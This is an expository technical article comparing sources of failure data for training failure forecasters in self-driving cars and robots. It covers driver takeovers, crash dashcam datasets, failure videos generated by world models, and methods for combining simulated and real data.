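Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads have records of real problems from disengagements, when a driver or a built-in safety check ends automated driving. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) trained a forecaster on disengagements in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, using sensor data from up to ten seconds before each one. In a related paper, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*, they classified recorded sequences as failures or successes and treated the car as a black box.

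The Technical University of Munich developed the system with BMW. According to eeNews Europe's *Early warning system for self-driving cars*, it could warn up to seven seconds ahead with over 85% accuracy. Kuhn says in TUM's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance* that every potentially critical situation on a test drive becomes a new training example. For a follow-up, *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, the researchers obtained more than 2,600 disengagements from over six months of BMW test drives on real roads. Most of the simulated datasets contain fewer failures.

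At the time, the team found no public data of this kind. Driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars have since become a source. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) uses ADAS-TO, a public dataset of recordings that volunteers contributed from their own cars. The dataset contains front-camera video around each takeover, matching data on the vehicle and on what its sensors detected, and a separate subset of safety-critical cases. *BATON* (2026) is a benchmark of transitions in both directions between driver and assistance system.

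#### What the takeover hides

When a driver takes over, the run is cut short, so engineers can only guess whether the takeover prevented a violation. Suppose drivers took over 1,000 times, and in 200 of those cases the car would otherwise have hit something (both numbers are invented). If engineers label every takeover as a violation, 80% of the labels are wrong. A forecaster that predicts 850 of the takeovers has a recall of 85% on these labels. But the 150 takeovers it missed could include from 0 to 150 of the 200 that prevented a collision, so its recall for collisions could be anywhere from 25% to 100%.

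Statisticians call such records censored, because observation stops before the outcome. Medical studies have the same problem when patients leave early, and standard methods can use the data collected up to that point. These methods assume that leaving is unrelated to whether a patient's condition is getting worse. Drivers take over mostly when they expect trouble, so the equivalent assumption fails in the risky situations that matter most for forecasting.

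Engineers can partly check whether a takeover was necessary. They can load the moment of the takeover into a simulator and let the car continue, as they would after a forecaster's alarm, but then the label depends on the simulator again. They can also look for similar moments when the driver left the system on. ADAS-TO has a published subset for comparing takeovers with episodes in which the assistance stayed on while the car followed another. If the car handled nearly all the similar moments without trouble, most of the takeovers were probably unnecessary. This comparison can mislead if drivers reacted to something the sensors didn't record, such as a child on the pavement.

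*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) defines failures by thresholds on speed and steering angle instead of by takeovers. Each choice of thresholds produced a different set of failures, so the researchers trained three failure predictors, one for each choice. Thresholds make labels consistent and easy to produce, but a large steering error, like other component errors, can be harmless, for example on a wide, empty road.

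Takeover data are most useful for predicting takeovers, so a company that wants to alert its test drivers earlier can train a forecaster directly on these data. For a collision forecaster, the recordings are better as a source of realistic situations than of labels.

### Crash video

Dashboard cameras record how incidents end. The Nexar dataset contains 1,500 videos, of which 400 show collisions, 350 near-collisions and 750 ordinary drives. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) compares it with nine other public datasets, including AoTA, which has 3,600 accident videos and 1,200 ordinary ones. A simulator can easily produce more failures than any of these datasets contain, but it can't match the light, reflections and road surfaces in real footage.

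Such clips can contain misleading patterns. According to *NSF-HRPT* (2026), every accident in the older DAD dataset happens in the last half-second (10 frames) of a five-second clip. A model could learn when to expect the crash just from the time since the clip began. In the Nexar study, the researchers gave the ordinary videos an invented event time, so that a model couldn't use a window's position in its video to predict whether a crash would follow.

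The usual measure of early warning, the average time between a model's first warning and the accident, can also be misleading because it is calculated only from videos with an accident. A model that gave a warning at the start of every video would get the best possible value.

*BADAS* (2025) presents two crash forecasters that predict only collisions involving the camera car, because drivers don't need warnings about accidents between other vehicles. One was trained on Nexar's 1,500 public videos and the other on 40,000 of the company's own. The researchers point out that predictions made too early would be false alarms in a real car. They found that the version trained on fewer videos did much worse on rare types of accident, since most of its examples were collisions between vehicles. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) mentions a successor, BADAS-2.0, which was also trained on a large collection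 of dashcam video.

Real footage therefore doesn't solve the problem of coverage. Fifteen hundred videos may include only a handful of crashes with an animal or a fallen tree, and researchers can't collect more on demand. A simulator can produce a thousand such crashes in a day, although the simulated animals may be unrealistic.

Crash videos also contain no outputs from the car's learned component and usually no exact distance to the other vehicle, which are two of the three inputs that Sharifi and colleagues use. Most of the drivers are human, so the videos show few mistakes by automated systems. They are better suited to learning how other road users cause accidents, because a van running a red light looks much the same from a driverless car as from any other. No collection of this size is likely to exist for taxiing aircraft.

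### Failures from a learned world model

Engineers can also use a world model, a neural network that has learned from video how scenes change. Given a starting image and a sequence of robot movements, it generates a video of what might happen next. A world model can start from a photograph of the real workplace, whereas a conventional simulator needs a geometric model of every object and equations for its motion.

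Engineers can generate a video of a failure by giving a world model the first image of a successful run and the robot's movements from a failed one. Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) did this in *FailureGen* for a two-armed robot that picks up a reel, passes it to its other arm and places it on a stack.

They used 66 of their 80 real recordings for training, 37 successful and 29 containing a failure. They adapted Nvidia's Cosmos world model to these recordings, combined the movements from each of 27 failures with two scenes from successful recordings, and generated two versions of every pair. They used 75 of the resulting 108 videos as training examples. The robot failed in the intended way in 69 of these and in another way in six.

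The researchers then trained a failure detector with and without the generated videos and tested both versions on 74 real runs from another session. Of these runs, 41 had no failures, and the others contained 36 in total.

| Training data | Failures detected | Average precision | Failure-free runs with an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training for this task | 25 of 36 | 0.04 | 41 of 41 |
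| 66 real runs | 28 of 36 | 0.41 | 5 of 41 |
| 66 real runs and 75 generated videos | 33 of 36 | 0.51 | 0 of 41 |

The generated videos seem to have helped, but the evidence is preliminary. The detectors differed on five runs, and all five favoured the one trained with generated videos. If the videos made no difference, all five would favour the same detector about 6% of the time. The second row shows the better of two detectors trained on real data alone. The other used fewer failure-free examples and detected only 21 failures, seven fewer. Changing the failure-free examples and training time therefore had a larger effect than the five extra detections gained from the generated videos, and these choices also differed between the detectors in the table.

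Santhosh and colleagues also tested two sizes of detector on three tasks from a public dataset. The smaller detector's recall rose from 82.5% to 96.7% for putting a can in a drawer, but stayed at 53.3% for placing a vial and a test tube in a rack.

These detectors recognise failures already under way, so none of them is a forecaster. Each generated video lasts only 3.2 seconds, too short for a lookback of 9 seconds and a horizon of 3. The method also starts from recorded failures, so it can show a familiar kind of drop with a different reel and table, but it has no source for a kind of failure that nobody has recorded.

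#### Can a model trained on successes show failures?

World models learn mostly from recordings of robots that succeed. *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five world models predict what happens to an object in simulated grasps that succeed or fail. The baseline was a copy of the first image, which amounts to predicting that nothing moves. The best model's error in the object's position was only 10.4% lower than the baseline's, and two models did worse than the baseline.

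The models predicted the robot much better than the objects it handled. For Cosmos3 Nano, the model the researchers studied most closely, the error in the gripper's position was 38% lower than for the copied image, but the error in the object's position was only 3% lower. In its videos, the gripper moved roughly as it should, but a bottle that should have been pushed over barely moved. A forecaster trained on such videos would learn that a bad grasp is harmless.

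The researchers then created 62,125 simulated runs with 96 objects by shifting or turning a successful grasp, or by closing the gripper at the wrong time, and 13,577 of these runs involved a failure. They trained the world models further on part of this data, about half of it from failed attempts. They also added two training signals, one that gave more weight to the area around the object and one that tracked points on its surface. Cosmos3 Nano's error in the object's position fell by 28.2%, and by 35.0% for objects missing from the new training data.

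The 300 recordings of real failures were used only for testing. The decibel scores measure how closely the generated images matched the real ones, and higher is better. The table includes a separate experiment that varied the share of failures in the data.

| Further training of Cosmos3 Nano | Error in object position, simulated runs | Image match, real failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.07 pixels | 20.80 dB |
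| Simulated successes only | 7.70 pixels | 21.23 dB |
| Half successes, half failures with a closed gripper | 7.06 pixels | 21.37 dB |
| Full method | 6.51 pixels | 21.48 dB |
| (Copy of the first image) | 9.38 pixels | 19.86 dB |

Training in simulation improved the videos of real failed attempts by 0.68 decibels, or roughly 15% less squared error per pixel. Successes alone produced 0.43 decibels of that gain, probably because they taught the model more about grasping in general. Replacing half of them with failures added 0.14 decibels, or about 3% less error, but another mix of successes and failures did slightly worse than successes alone. An image score is also a weak test, because a dropped object can occupy a small part of the picture, so it remains unknown whether the model predicts real drops and slips more accurately.

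The benefit of adding failures is clearer in simulation. They reduced the error by 18% for failed grasps with a closed gripper but raised it by about 3% for objects the robot held successfully. The researchers conclude that a model needs both kinds of data.

They also compared pairs of runs that began with the same image but continued with different movements, and measured how well the model predicted the difference between the outcomes. Before the extra training, Cosmos3 Nano did worse than if it had predicted no difference. Afterwards its error was 43.3% lower. This test is especially relevant to forecasting because a forecaster has to learn such differences, for example why one grasp holds and another, a centimetre to the side, slips.

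This is much less of a problem for training detectors than for training forecasters. If a generated video shows a reel on the floor, the label "dropped" is correct and a detector can learn from it, even if the same movements would not have caused a drop in reality. A forecaster learns the link between the first few seconds and the ending, and the world model may get that link wrong. Santhosh and colleagues used human reviewers to remove bad videos, but reviewers who can spot a reel that melts into the table can't easily judge whether a real reel would have slipped half a second later.

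Before developers use a world model to generate training data, they can test it on recorded failures and successes that they have set aside. They give the model the first image and the movements from each recording, and count how often it generates the recorded outcome. If it turns 12 of 40 real failures into successes, about 30% of the failures it should generate would be missing or labeled "safe".

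### How the sources compare

| Source | Number of failures | Truth of labels | Coverage | Fidelity | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated failures | Thousands | Exact for the simulator, sometimes wrong for the real machine | Whatever engineers vary | Depends on the simulator | Low per run once a simulator exists |
| Normal real runs | None | Reliable, but with no information about which new situations are dangerous | Ordinary operation | Real | Low |
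| Driver takeovers | Thousands for a large fleet | Record a decision, not an outcome | Situations that worry drivers | Real until the takeover | High, unless public data suit the task |
| Crash video | Hundreds to thousands | Real outcomes, with timing marked by people | Mostly common collisions | Real images, but mostly human drivers | Low for public data |
| Generated failures | Many, from a few real ones | Correct for the video, uncertain for the real machine | Known failures in new scenes | Weak when objects touch or fall | Computing, human review and some real failures |

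Only simulated failures provide many complete runs with an exact safety metric, so they remain the natural basis for a forecaster of that metric. The other sources can correct some of the errors in the simulated data.

### Combining a large simulated set with a small real one

The simplest method is to train the forecaster on simulated runs and then briefly on real ones. If the second stage goes on too long, the forecaster may lose what it learned about violations, because the small set of real runs contains few or none. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping some simulated failures in the second stage or by adjusting only a small part of the network.

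Engineers can also train on both sets at once and give each real run more weight. The best weight depends on how wrong the simulator is and how few real runs there are. Suppose that after a certain history, a violation follows in 10% of simulated runs, and that the simulator's probabilities are typically off by 4 percentage points. In 20 real runs with the same history, three end in a violation, or 15%, with a standard error of 8 points. If the two errors are independent and centred on zero, the best weight for the real estimate is

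simulator error² / (simulator error² + sampling error²) = 4² / (4² + 8²) = 0.2.

The combined estimate is 0.2 · 15% + 0.8 · 10% = 11%. With 200 real runs and the same 15%, the sampling error falls to about 2.5 points, so the weight on the real runs rises to about 0.7 and the estimate rises to about 13.6%. A handful of real runs should change the forecasts only slightly, but a few hundred can count for more than the simulator's results. In practice engineers don't know the simulator's typical error, but they can try several weights and choose the one that works best on real runs they have set aside.

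A third option is to correct the trained forecaster's output without retraining it. If the real aircraft ends up an average of 0.3 metres farther from the centreline than forecast, engineers can add 0.3 metres to every forecast. A correction with one or two numbers needs only a few dozen real runs, which can be ordinary ones. Such a correction can't fix a forecaster whose training data included no glare, and an error measured near the centreline may be different 4.5 metres away from it.

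Real data can also be reserved for setting the alarm threshold. Santhosh and colleagues trained on real and generated videos but chose the threshold using 14 real recordings. Real runs can likewise be used to recalibrate a conformal margin.

Developers can also run the forecaster alongside an unfamiliarity monitor trained on normal real runs. If either can stop the vehicle, their false alarms add up, as FIPER's results show. It may be better for the vehicle to slow down in an unfamiliar scene and stop only when the forecaster predicts a violation.

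With all these methods, some real failures should stay out of training so that engineers can test the result. Runs generated or reconstructed from those failures should stay out too. Santhosh and colleagues took the movements and scenes for their generated videos only from training recordings, because a video based on a test run would have exposed the detector to part of the test data during training.
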